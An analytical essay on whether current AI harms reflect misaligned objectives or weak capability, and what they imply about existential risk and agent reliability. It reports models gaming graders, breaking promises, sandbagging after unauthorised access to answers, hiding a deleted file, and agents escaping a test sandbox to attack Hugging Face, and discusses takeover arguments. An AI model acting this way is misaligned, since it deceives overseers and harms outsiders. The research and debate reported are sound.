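| Dutch benefits risk model | Partly shrink | Mixed, plus harsh rules |
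| Robodebt | Stay the same | Wrong rule, which officials kept using |

Classifying these failures as alignment or ability is a judgement call, and some are both. Epic's model had partly the wrong objective, because even a perfect predictor of when clinicians would step in could fail to flag patients they had overlooked. But it also ranked patients poorly, which is a failure of ability.

MiDAS would have accused fewer people if it had assigned their pay to the right weeks. But even a perfect detector of mismatches would have treated an employer's clerical error as fraud. A better version of the Dutch model would have copied officials' past decisions more closely, including their mistakes.

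The test barely applies to Robodebt, because dividing annual income by 26 doesn't optimise anything and can't be done better. The government chose a bad rule and kept it against legal advice, so calling this misaligned AI would understate the officials' responsibility.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) doubt that this kind of technical sorting captures what goes wrong. They looked for real cases of three problems that Amodei and colleagues had described. One case was a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. Investigators also blamed the driver's overreliance on Autopilot and Tesla's poor method of checking that drivers were paying attention.

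Another example is IBM's Watson, which based its cancer advice on guidelines and journals because its developers could not get patient records. When regulators approved a new drug based on data from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors rewrote the lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that investigators hardly ever attribute failures like these to a technical malfunction, and mostly find a breakdown between the system, its users and the organisation around it. But a handful of cases picked as illustrations can't show how often this happens. The organisational causes are real, but the test is still useful. A Tesla that could detect the truck would have braked even with an inattentive driver, so that crash is still mainly an ability failure.

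### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product. Its risk score for each patient was actually a prediction of what their care would cost.

According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the programme automatically picked out patients at or above the 97th percentile of the score and consulted the doctors of those between the 55th and 96th. The researchers compared the scores with how ill the patients actually were.

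Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that, among patients classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients.

The reason was unequal access to care. Less is spent on people who find it harder to see a doctor, and the software treated lower spending as a sign of better health. It wasn't bad at its task, which was to predict costs, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, notes that it did so equally well for Black and white patients. Comparing error rates across racial groups is usually a sensible check for bias, but here it would have found nothing, because it would have measured errors in predicting costs rather than health.

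To see how much the proxy mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. According to NIHCM, a non-profit that publishes summaries of health research, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

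That simulation measures the size of the problem, not the performance of a repaired product, though the researchers also tried algorithms with other targets. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The mechanism probably holds wherever the software predicts cost and some patients have less access to care.

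In an invented example, two patients are equally ill, but one sees a doctor regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other can't get time off work and costs $7,000. A crude algorithm that predicts cost from age and diagnosis alone might give them the same score, while a perfect one would score them $3,000 apart. Making the software better at predicting cost would therefore preserve the gap and might widen it, which makes this an alignment failure.

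It was also fairly easy to fix, because the designers could change the target. The 2025 study describes a tool for comparing possible targets, in this case total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. The tool needed the records of only 1,024 patients, 3 percent of those available, to identify the target that produced the least bias. The hard part was suspecting a problem, since the software did what its documentation described.

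The answer depends partly on whose intentions count. Predicting cost is a mistake if a health system wants to find the sickest patients. But if an insurer wants to find the patients who will cost it the most, the software does what the insurer wants. The conflict is then between the insurer and its patients, and engineers can't settle it by specifying the objective more carefully.

### Ranking by engagement

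Social media feeds raise the same problem, and researchers could compare a system that optimises with one that doesn't. In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, such as by replying or lingering for two minutes. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February of that year. They collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. They then showed each person their tweets in shuffled order and asked questions about each one, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

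Users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the plain feed. The ranked political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets left people feeling worse about their political opponents.

Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so the algorithm was succeeding at something close to its target. Because the chronological feed optimises nothing, comparing it with the ranked feed comes close to a direct test of what more optimisation does. Users reported that the political part of their feed was worse when it was ranked.

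The damage is harder to establish. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and the study measured their reactions at only one point in time. Milli and colleagues cite experiments of up to three months on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on how people felt about the other side.

The researchers also tried a different objective, re-sorting each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person had said they wanted. The re-sorted feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. What people say they want is also a proxy, with its own side effects. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without narrowing people's feeds in this way, though the researchers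 had only a small pool of tweets to choose from.

### The argument for shared roots

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out in practical terms the already familiar idea that everyday AI accidents and catastrophic ones have the same technical roots. Dario Amodei, then at Google and now head of Anthropic, and his co-authors wrote that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence. They defined an accident as harmful, unexpected behaviour by a system whose designer intended a different result, and illustrated it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

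A robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover the mess or disable its camera. One rewarded only for moving a box might knock over a vase on the way. A robot experimenting with ways to mop might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and one that learned to clean offices might be dangerous in a factory.

Amodei and colleagues expected such problems to matter more as AI advanced, for three reasons. Developers were making more use of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They were also putting systems into more complex environments and giving them more autonomy, so people would have less chance to correct a mistake before it did harm.

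As systems become more capable, some problems on the list should get worse and others should ease. A more capable robot would be better at hiding the mess, but it should also be better at noticing that it was in a factory. So the case for shared roots is strongest for wrong objectives. Distribution shift, the office robot's problem in the factory, could still do more damage as systems gain autonomy because the stakes would be higher, even if more capable systems didn't make the mistake more often.

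In 2016 this was a forecast about a fictional robot. Current language models provide real evidence.

### Models that learn to please their grader

Developers now train language models heavily by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers want the model to do the task properly. If the grader rewards that, a model that does whatever the grader rewards will get the same score as one that does what the developers want, so training doesn't favour either one.

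Højmark and colleagues, working at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate failures of alignment from failures of ability. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which said that OpenAI's graders reward finishing a task at any cost while its leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy of each version on documents with the two preferences swapped.

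They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. Keeping the promise meant failing the task. This is how often the models broke it:

| Stage of training | Documents said graders reward finishing | Documents said graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. It also grew when the conflict was over something trivial, like single or double quotation marks. It changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, so the later versions weren't just learning the documents better.

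On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was smaller and less certain. Because OpenAI hadn't given these versions safety training, the results don't show that any released model breaks promises 87 percent of the time.

They do show how tests can miss a wrongly learned objective. When the documents said that graders reward honesty, the late version broke fewer promises than the early one. Anyone who tested the model only under that condition would have concluded that training had made it more honest.

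The health algorithm's designers could look up its target and change it. Fixing o3 is harder because nobody wrote the objective "please the grader" into it. Penalising bad behaviour may not remove that objective, since the model can learn to avoid only the behaviour the grader penalises and continue the rest.

More recent models show signs of the same thing. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a Claude Mythos model that got unauthorised access to a task's correct answers. The model then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

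### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, compared with 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5, but the uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference between the highest and lowest rates. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't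 report it.

These figures seem to count against the worry that more capable systems will behave worse, because some of the strongest models cheat least. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, more than three times as often as its successor. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat on hacking tests, but it found no clear trend towards more or less cheating as capability increased. It attributes the differences between models largely to how developers train them.

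That fits the test, which is about what happens when a system gets better at what it *already* optimises. A new model can be more capable and also have a better objective, because its developers worked on both. The results therefore suggest that developers can reduce cheating a good deal if they try, but that greater capability alone won't reduce it.

Some of the cheating may be a failure of ability rather than alignment. AISI found that models often described their cheating as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules, and more capable models should misread instructions less often. A low cheating rate is also ambiguous, because a model that has learned to please graders should do well on a test of cheating if it detects that it is being graded, as the o3 experiment illustrates.

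Cheating on tests has also harmed outsiders. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a bulletin board they weren't supposed to have, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. The attack happened because the agents were good at pursuing a score, which makes it a very clear alignment failure.

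### How much of the record is misalignment?

Nobody has sorted a representative sample of AI harms into failures of alignment and failures of ability, so any answer is rough. The largest collection of complaints about AI agents, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, gathers 3,607 reports from public posts, mostly by the sort of people who use programming forums. A language model sorted the reports, and nobody has verified them. It labelled 6 percent as reward hacking and 43 percent as overeagerness. Overeagerness could reflect a wrong objective or a misunderstood request. The model rated 121 reports, or 3.4 percent, as severe.

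Few of the cases of serious harm described so far are alignment failures in the strict sense. Better recognition of people and objects would have prevented the Uber death, and a better face matcher would have prevented most of the wrongful arrests. The fraud systems are mixed, but even there the worst damage came from officials who treated a flag as proof, and none of the harm to the people accused came from software that had become too good at pursuing a goal.

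The share would probably be higher if the count included harms that nobody reports. The health algorithm and others like it affected millions of patients, but those who were never offered extra care had no reason to contact an incident database. Engagement ranking reaches even more people, though its harm to each person is small and disputed.

The clearest alignment failures are the newest, and they come mostly from tests of general models that act on their own. The health algorithm, the o3 experiment and the attack on Hugging Face are better evidence that AI systems can competently pursue the wrong thing than car crashes and false arrests, which are mostly evidence that organisations will put a system to work before it can do the job.

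## What can a harm today show about a catastrophe later?

A harm today can show that organisations deploy AI systems before anyone knows they are good enough, which is one of the things that would have to go wrong for AI to cause an existential catastrophe. It shows much less about whether a far more capable system would try to take control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates the harm that general-purpose AI already does from further risks that "have not yet materialised". Anyone who argues from present harms to those further risks needs additional premises to connect them.

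### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Organisations have deployed AI systems that nobody had shown to be good enough, and these systems have harmed people.
2. This happened because developers can't make AI systems reliably behave as intended, and because organisations gain from deploying early while other people bear the harm.
3. Both causes will still operate when AI systems are far more capable.
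4. Organisations will therefore probably deploy some very capable systems that don't reliably do what people intend.
5. At least one of those systems will act against people in a way they can neither stop nor recover from, most likely by seeking power.
6. AI therefore poses an existential risk.

The wrongful arrests, false fraud findings and road deaths show that the harm is real and give some evidence about its causes. They give very little evidence about whether a powerful system would seek power.

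People use the cases in three ways and often switch between them. Some use a case as an illustration, to make an abstract failure easy to picture. Some make the common-cause argument, that whatever produced the present harm could also produce a catastrophe. Others argue from the track record that societies have deployed systems too early before and so may do it again.

### Illustration

"The system optimised a proxy" means little to most people until they hear about health software that treated patients as healthy because their care had cost little. A familiar case can also answer someone who dismisses AI catastrophe as science fiction. *Current AI harms are also sci-fi*, a post on an online forum, points out that many of today's harms appeared in fiction first. In Isaac Asimov's 1958 story "All the Troubles of the World", officials put a man under house arrest because a computer has predicted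 a murder. Police forces now use software to forecast crime.

A reader of the post replied that people who describe extinction from AI as science fiction usually mean that nobody has shown how it could happen using things we know to be possible. Many ideas from fiction, such as teleportation, aren't close to happening. The reply seems right, because an illustration can help someone understand a claim but gives them hardly any reason to believe it.

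### Brauner and Chan's common causes

In May 2023 more than 100 AI professors, along with other academics and AI executives, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics complained that it distracted from the harm AI was already doing. Brauner and Chan (2023), who had helped write the statement and collect signatures, replied in the Time magazine essay *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that the two problems have the same causes.

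They argue that there are two root causes. The first is that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave exactly as intended, as with the health algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need. The second is competitive pressure combined with limited accountability, which encourages organisations to skimp on safety checks. They cite Microsoft, which rushed out a Bing chatbot that threatened and insulted users, and the Dutch tax authority, which they say replaced human judgement with AI for efficiency.

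They then extend both causes into the future. AI systems may surpass people at persuasion, planning and inventing technology, the kinds of abilities that let humans control the fate of other species. Competition would push organisations to replace expensive workers with AI, give it more autonomy and cut back on testing, until AI controlled much of the economy and the armed forces. If nobody had learned by then how to make AI systems do what people intend, systems with conflicting goals could marginalise humanity or wipe it out.

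Their examples don't all fit. The health algorithm is a weak example of unreliable behaviour, because it did what its designers had built it to do. Bing is a better one, since Microsoft plainly didn't want its chatbot to threaten customers. The Dutch case also fits poorly, because staff still examined the applications that the model scored highest, and a tax authority has no competitors.

The Dutch and Bing cases share a broader cause. In both, an organisation expected to gain by going ahead, and other people bore much of the harm. That incentive doesn't depend on how the technology works, so it could easily outlast today's AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a related argument from past disasters in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. It treats harm from AI as the product of people, technology, organisations and incentives acting together, so better models alone won't make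 AI safe.

But aviation has also become extremely safe, even though airlines still face commercial pressure and pilots still make mistakes. A cause can persist while institutions learn to contain it. The common-cause argument therefore needs evidence both that these causes will persist and that institutions won't learn to contain them in time.

### The track record

Someone who relies on the track record doesn't need to identify the causes so precisely. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) examine the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. "Normalization of deviance" means that people gradually accept departures from their own safety standards because nothing terrible has happened yet. The researchers argue that organisations building AI face the same pressures, however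 capable their systems become.

This is plausible, but all three of their cases ended in disaster. To know how well these pressures predict disaster, we would also need to know how many organisations faced them and avoided disaster. A fair track record for AI would have to include the Swedish breast-screening trial and Waymo's low injury rate as well as MiDAS and Uber.

### How far should the record change anyone's mind?

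Under Bayes' rule, evidence supports a claim to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose someone initially sees a 50 percent chance that society will mishandle dangerous AI. Suppose also that careless deployment of today's systems is 90 percent likely if society will mishandle dangerous AI and 60 percent likely if it won't. The second figure is fairly high because a society may be careless when little is at stake and still be careful later.

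Suppose there are 100 possible worlds. In 50 of them people will mishandle dangerous AI, and in the other 50 they won't. Careless deployment occurs today in 45 of the first group and 30 of the second. Since we do see careless deployment, the probability that we will mishandle dangerous AI is 45 out of 75, or 60 percent. The same calculation gives the share of sepsis alerts that are right, with the base rate in place of the starting probability.

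The rise from 50 to 60 percent is modest, and it depends heavily on how likely today's carelessness would be in a world that will later handle dangerous AI well. If that likelihood were 85 percent instead of 60, the new probability would be only 51 percent, and if it were 30 percent, the new probability would be 75 percent. Nobody can measure this likelihood, so people who agree about every case in the record can still reasonably disagree about what the cases show.

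More scandals of the same kind don't add much evidence, because once we know that organisations deploy AI carelessly, we should expect more wrongful arrests whether or not society will handle dangerous AI well. Someone who mistakenly treated ten scandals as independent evidence, each as strong as in the example, would end up at 98 percent.

What people do after a warning is probably more informative. A society that will be careful later may well make mistakes now, but it should be less likely to carry on after a warning, as Australia did with Robodebt after government lawyers had objected. A commenter on LessWrong, suspected spinozist, sees plenty of cases in which people dismissed worrying AI behaviour in a way that would be catastrophic if the system were much more powerful, but can't think of many in which people failed to align a current system because the technical problem was too hard.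 If that's right, present failures are better evidence about institutions than about the difficulty of alignment.

### Would a superhuman system seek power?

Most present harms are not evidence for or against a later catastrophe. A detective is about equally likely to arrest the wrong person because of a facial recognition match whether or not a superhuman AI system would one day seek power. By Bayes' rule, an observation that is equally likely in both cases does not change the probability of either.

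This limits how much present harms can affect an overall estimate of the risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires society to mishandle dangerous AI and the mishandled system to seize power. Suppose also that the record of present harms raises the estimated chance of mishandling from 50 to 60 percent. Someone who thinks a mishandled system has a 10 percent chance of seizing power would raise their estimate of the total risk from 5 to 6 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is 80 percent would go from 40 to 48 percent. The record raises both estimates by a fifth but does nothing to settle their disagreement about how likely a mishandled system is to seize power.

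Real disagreements are at least this wide. In an informal 2021 survey of AI safety researchers, described in Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory*, some put the chance of serious risks from misalignment below 5 percent and others put it above 95 percent.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains why the claim about power needs its own argument. Power would help an agent achieve almost any goal, but it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power by any means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. For AI to be an existential risk in this way, a system would have to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

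Thorstad argues that known examples of AI systems with the wrong goals fall far short of a catastrophe. One system, rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad expects more capable systems to understand better what people want, and reports that GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. The refusal is weak evidence, because a model's answers may not match its actions.

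Some recent incidents are more relevant to existential risk than wrongful arrests are. The attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents gained access they weren't supposed to have, should slightly raise our estimate of the probability that AI systems will seek power, though seeking a high score on a test is far short of seeking control of the world. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but judged it unclear whether they would do so in ways extreme enough to threaten humanity. It called the overall evidence "concerning but inconclusive", and argued that being unable to rule out such a risk is itself a serious concern.

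### Fixes that may not carry over

Fixing present harms may teach people how to prevent a catastrophe, so these harms may matter for existential risk even if they don't make it more likely. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, thought the AI of the time was too limited to threaten humanity's existence. But they argued that solutions to its safety problems could be useful later if they also worked on much more capable systems. They made a similar argument about fairness, accountability and transparency, because poor governance of an AI system becomes more dangerous as the system affects more of the world.

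They also warned that a fix that works only on today's systems, such as switching off a system when it malfunctions, could give people a false sense of security. The University of Michigan's hospital could easily switch off Epic's sepsis alerts, because its staff could manage without them and the software did nothing to resist. Switching off a system that ran a country's food distribution might be politically impossible, and a more capable system might make plans to prevent anyone from switching it off.

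Critch and Krueger are especially concerned about "prepotent" AI, which would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and could not be stopped by any group of people. They worry that success in controlling weaker systems could make competing developers more willing to deploy systems close to this level. A good record of fixing ordinary failures would then increase the danger, unless someone had also checked that the fixes still worked on the more capable systems.

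### Can people learn from their mistakes?

People usually survive present harms and can learn from them. Michigan refunded claimants, Epic rebuilt its sepsis model, and Uber changed its software after one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. These fixes came too late for Herzberg, but they may have protected other people. Humanity could recover even from some enormous disasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls widespread harm "catastrophic" if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allows recovery. Present harms could therefore seem reassuring, because each is a chance to fix something while the stakes are low.

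People don't always take that chance. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting incident reports doesn't reduce risk unless someone also works out the causes and changes what organisations do. Idaho instead abolished the procedure that let staff correct its formula's budgets. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests that losing the ability to notice and correct errors may matter more than any single disastrous output, and recommends that safety reviews check whether an AI system weakens that ability.

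Engineers made planes safe partly by studying crashes, but as Critch and Krueger note, nobody can learn from an error that causes human extinction. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) contrasts a plane crash, which does limited damage, with the escape of an engineered virus, which becomes harder to contain as it spreads. An AI system that copied itself and gathered power would be more like the virus.

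Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, uses space probes to make this point in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). Engineers could fix some problems with NASA's Viking 1 Mars lander after launch by sending it software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they could no longer reach the lander to correct the mistake.

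NASA lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked during its 11 months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions exactly. Yudkowsky argues that AI has a similar problem, because people can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill them, and a stronger system may behave differently.

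But having only one chance doesn't mean failure is likely. One reader pointed out that Germany also had only one chance to get past France's Maginot Line in 1940, and succeeded. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) gives the moon landing as an example of people getting something difficult right the first time, after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough. People might likewise catch a weaker AI system trying to take over and learn from that. Yudkowsky agrees such experience would help but doubts it would be enough.

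They disagree about how closely dealing with today's harms resembles dealing with a catastrophe. Responding to a wrongful arrest is poor practice for controlling a system that resists control, but it can teach a government how to investigate a failure, suspend a system and compensate the people harmed.

Carlsmith also argues that people should try to avoid facing a single decisive test, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no one AI system could take over. He thinks guarding against many systems acting together would be harder. The more failures people can contain this way, the more useful their experience with smaller failures will be.

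### Weak systems and strong ones

Many present harms happened because a system was too weak, as when software failed to recognise a pedestrian. A takeover would require a system that planned well and rarely blundered, so these harms seem to be evidence about a different kind of system. The smaller group of alignment failures is more relevant to the risk of a takeover.

Another objection is economic. Transformer quotes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, as saying in 2023 that customers and regulators would put "huge pressures" on companies to get rid of unaligned systems. Carlsmith partly agrees. If nobody could build a cleaning robot that didn't kill cats, he expects few people would buy one, so few cats would die. He worries more about systems that behave well enough to be worth using but would seek power if they got the opportunity.

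Some present harms are relevant to a later catastrophe because they show how people can trust a system on evidence that doesn't justify it. Hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model even though it missed most cases, because its reported accuracy looked good and few hospitals could check it. People could make the same mistake with a very capable system that had passed its tests but had dangerous goals.

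However, the mistake would be harder to discover with the more capable system. Carlsmith points out that an AI system, unlike a plane or a nuclear plant, might try to look safer than it is by behaving well during testing so that people would deploy it. Researchers exposed the weakness in Epic's model by testing it more carefully, but that might not work on a system that could tell when someone was testing it.

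## If today's systems are so unreliable, why fear later ones?

Today's AI systems may become reliable, and a system can do remarkable or dangerous things long before it is dependable. In 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the most famous conjecture in mathematics. In a test the same year, another Claude model failed a third of its attempts at routine office tasks such as changing a hotel booking.

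### The sceptical argument

Raji and colleagues argued against worrying in 2022, writing that if the danger of AI is that it will work too well, "it is a ...". People who fear that a powerful system will pursue the wrong goal assume that engineers can build a system to carry out any clearly stated goal, and that the hard part is therefore choosing the goal. Idaho's officials knew what they wanted from their budget formula, but a judge found the formula unreliable.

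Raji and colleagues call such fears "wishful worries", a phrase they take from Vinsel, a scholar of technology. He argues that critics of a technology often repeat its sellers' claims but treat them as alarming instead of exciting. For example, many people feared that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica could sway elections by targeting voters according to their personalities, but its product was barely better than chance at judging personality.

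The argument is strongest when applied to a takeover, which would require far more skill than most of the failed systems had. The failures also occurred across welfare, policing, medicine and transport, so they can't be blamed on one bad company. On this view, the record is a reason to worry less about superhuman AI and more about officials buying software that doesn't work.

### What has changed since 2022

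The best AI systems can now do things that almost nobody expected in 2022. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and uses Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers and announced the next day that every step was valid. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids.

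AI has also improved at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects worth an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *ai agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human graders compare the agent's work with a professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent did at least as well. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of this gain came from better software around the models, but that software also makes the agents more useful in practice.

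A sceptic could accept all this and still reasonably reply that a proof by Claude does nothing to improve the fraud software a welfare agency bought years ago. Even on the Remote Labor Index, the best agent did worse than a professional on nearly six projects in ten.

Mistakes also do less harm in mathematics than in most fields, because a computer can reject a bad proof and the model can try again. Claude could have failed a thousand times on the way to the Riemann hypothesis, and the failures wouldn't have mattered as long as one attempt succeeded. When an agency's software decides an unemployment claim, the claimant can't have it retry until it gets the answer right.

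The recent results refute the claim that AI doesn't work at all, but they don't show whether it works dependably enough to carry out a long plan in the real world, where failed attempts can't be discarded.

### How small errors add up

Capability is about what a system can do, and reliability is about how consistently it does it. The two can differ a great deal on long jobs. Suppose a job has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the job. If mistakes are independent of one another, the agent completes the job with probability *p*ⁿ:

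| Success on each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that looks almost perfect on each step can therefore fail most long jobs. This supports the sceptic's argument, because taking over the world would presumably require more than 100 steps.

But the table also shows how suddenly agents could become dependable. Raising an agent's success rate on a single step from 99 to 99.9 percent would be hardly noticeable to a user, but over 100 steps it raises the chance of success from 37 to 90 percent. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent do jobs ten times as long with about the same chance of success. The failure of agents at long jobs this year is therefore weak evidence that they will fail at them in two years.

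Real agents don't fit the formula exactly. They can correct some mistakes, so an agent that gets 99 percent of steps right and repairs nine-tenths of its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99.9 percent right. But their mistakes aren't always independent, because an agent that misunderstands the job at the start may get every later step wrong.

### Are agents becoming more reliable?

Agents have become more reliable much more slowly than they have become capable, according to Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The team, based at Princeton, took four questions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve measures:

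| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Run every task five times |
| Robustness | Does it cope with changed conditions? | Reword the request, make tools fail, change data formats |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to be wrong? | Ask how confident it is and compare this with the result |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Have a language model look for broken rules and rate their severity |

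One of these measures scores how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task. An agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its runs scores (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three runs out of five. Constant failure gets full marks because the measure separates reliability from accuracy. Staff can much more easily learn to work with an agent that always succeeds at the same 60 percent of tasks than with one that has a 60 percent chance of succeeding at any task.

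The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GPT-4 Turbo was among the oldest, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the newest. The models worked on 165 research tasks, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks. The customer-service test originally had 50 tasks, but the team left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

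Over those 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little, improving moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks. The agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to attempt a task.

Newer models broke fewer rules and better estimated how often they would be right. But on the research tasks, they had not clearly improved at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest had got worse. An agent that accurately estimates its success rate at 80 percent is much less useful if it can't identify which fifth of its work to check.

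The overall score probably understates the progress. Most models already scored close to the maximum at coping with broken tools and changed formats, so these two measures, which make up two-ninths of the total, had little room to rise. The total also leaves out safety, which improved. The researchers had a good reason for leaving it out, since an average can make an agent look fine even if it causes a disaster one time in a hundred. The study used only two sets of tasks, which is a narrow basis for a claim about AI agents in general, and it tested none of the models behind the most recent gains on the Remote Labor Index.

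Some people argue that reliability will improve without separate work, because a system that never makes mistakes is automatically consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at perfect accuracy but say that current models are far from it. On any fixed set of tasks, the gap between capability and reliability must close as accuracy approaches 100 percent. But people tend to give better agents harder tasks, where the gap can reopen.

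### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Newer models still show a large gap. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as processing a refund, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to an application. Each agent dealt with a simulated customer and a set of company records, and a program then checked the records. The agent failed if it made a wrong change, missed a necessary one or made an extra one. The researchers ran every task 20 times with each model.

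| | Average success | Tasks on which all 20 runs succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 beat Kimi-K3 by only nine points on average, but by 30 points when every run had to succeed. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89 percent of the tasks but was dependable on about one in nine.

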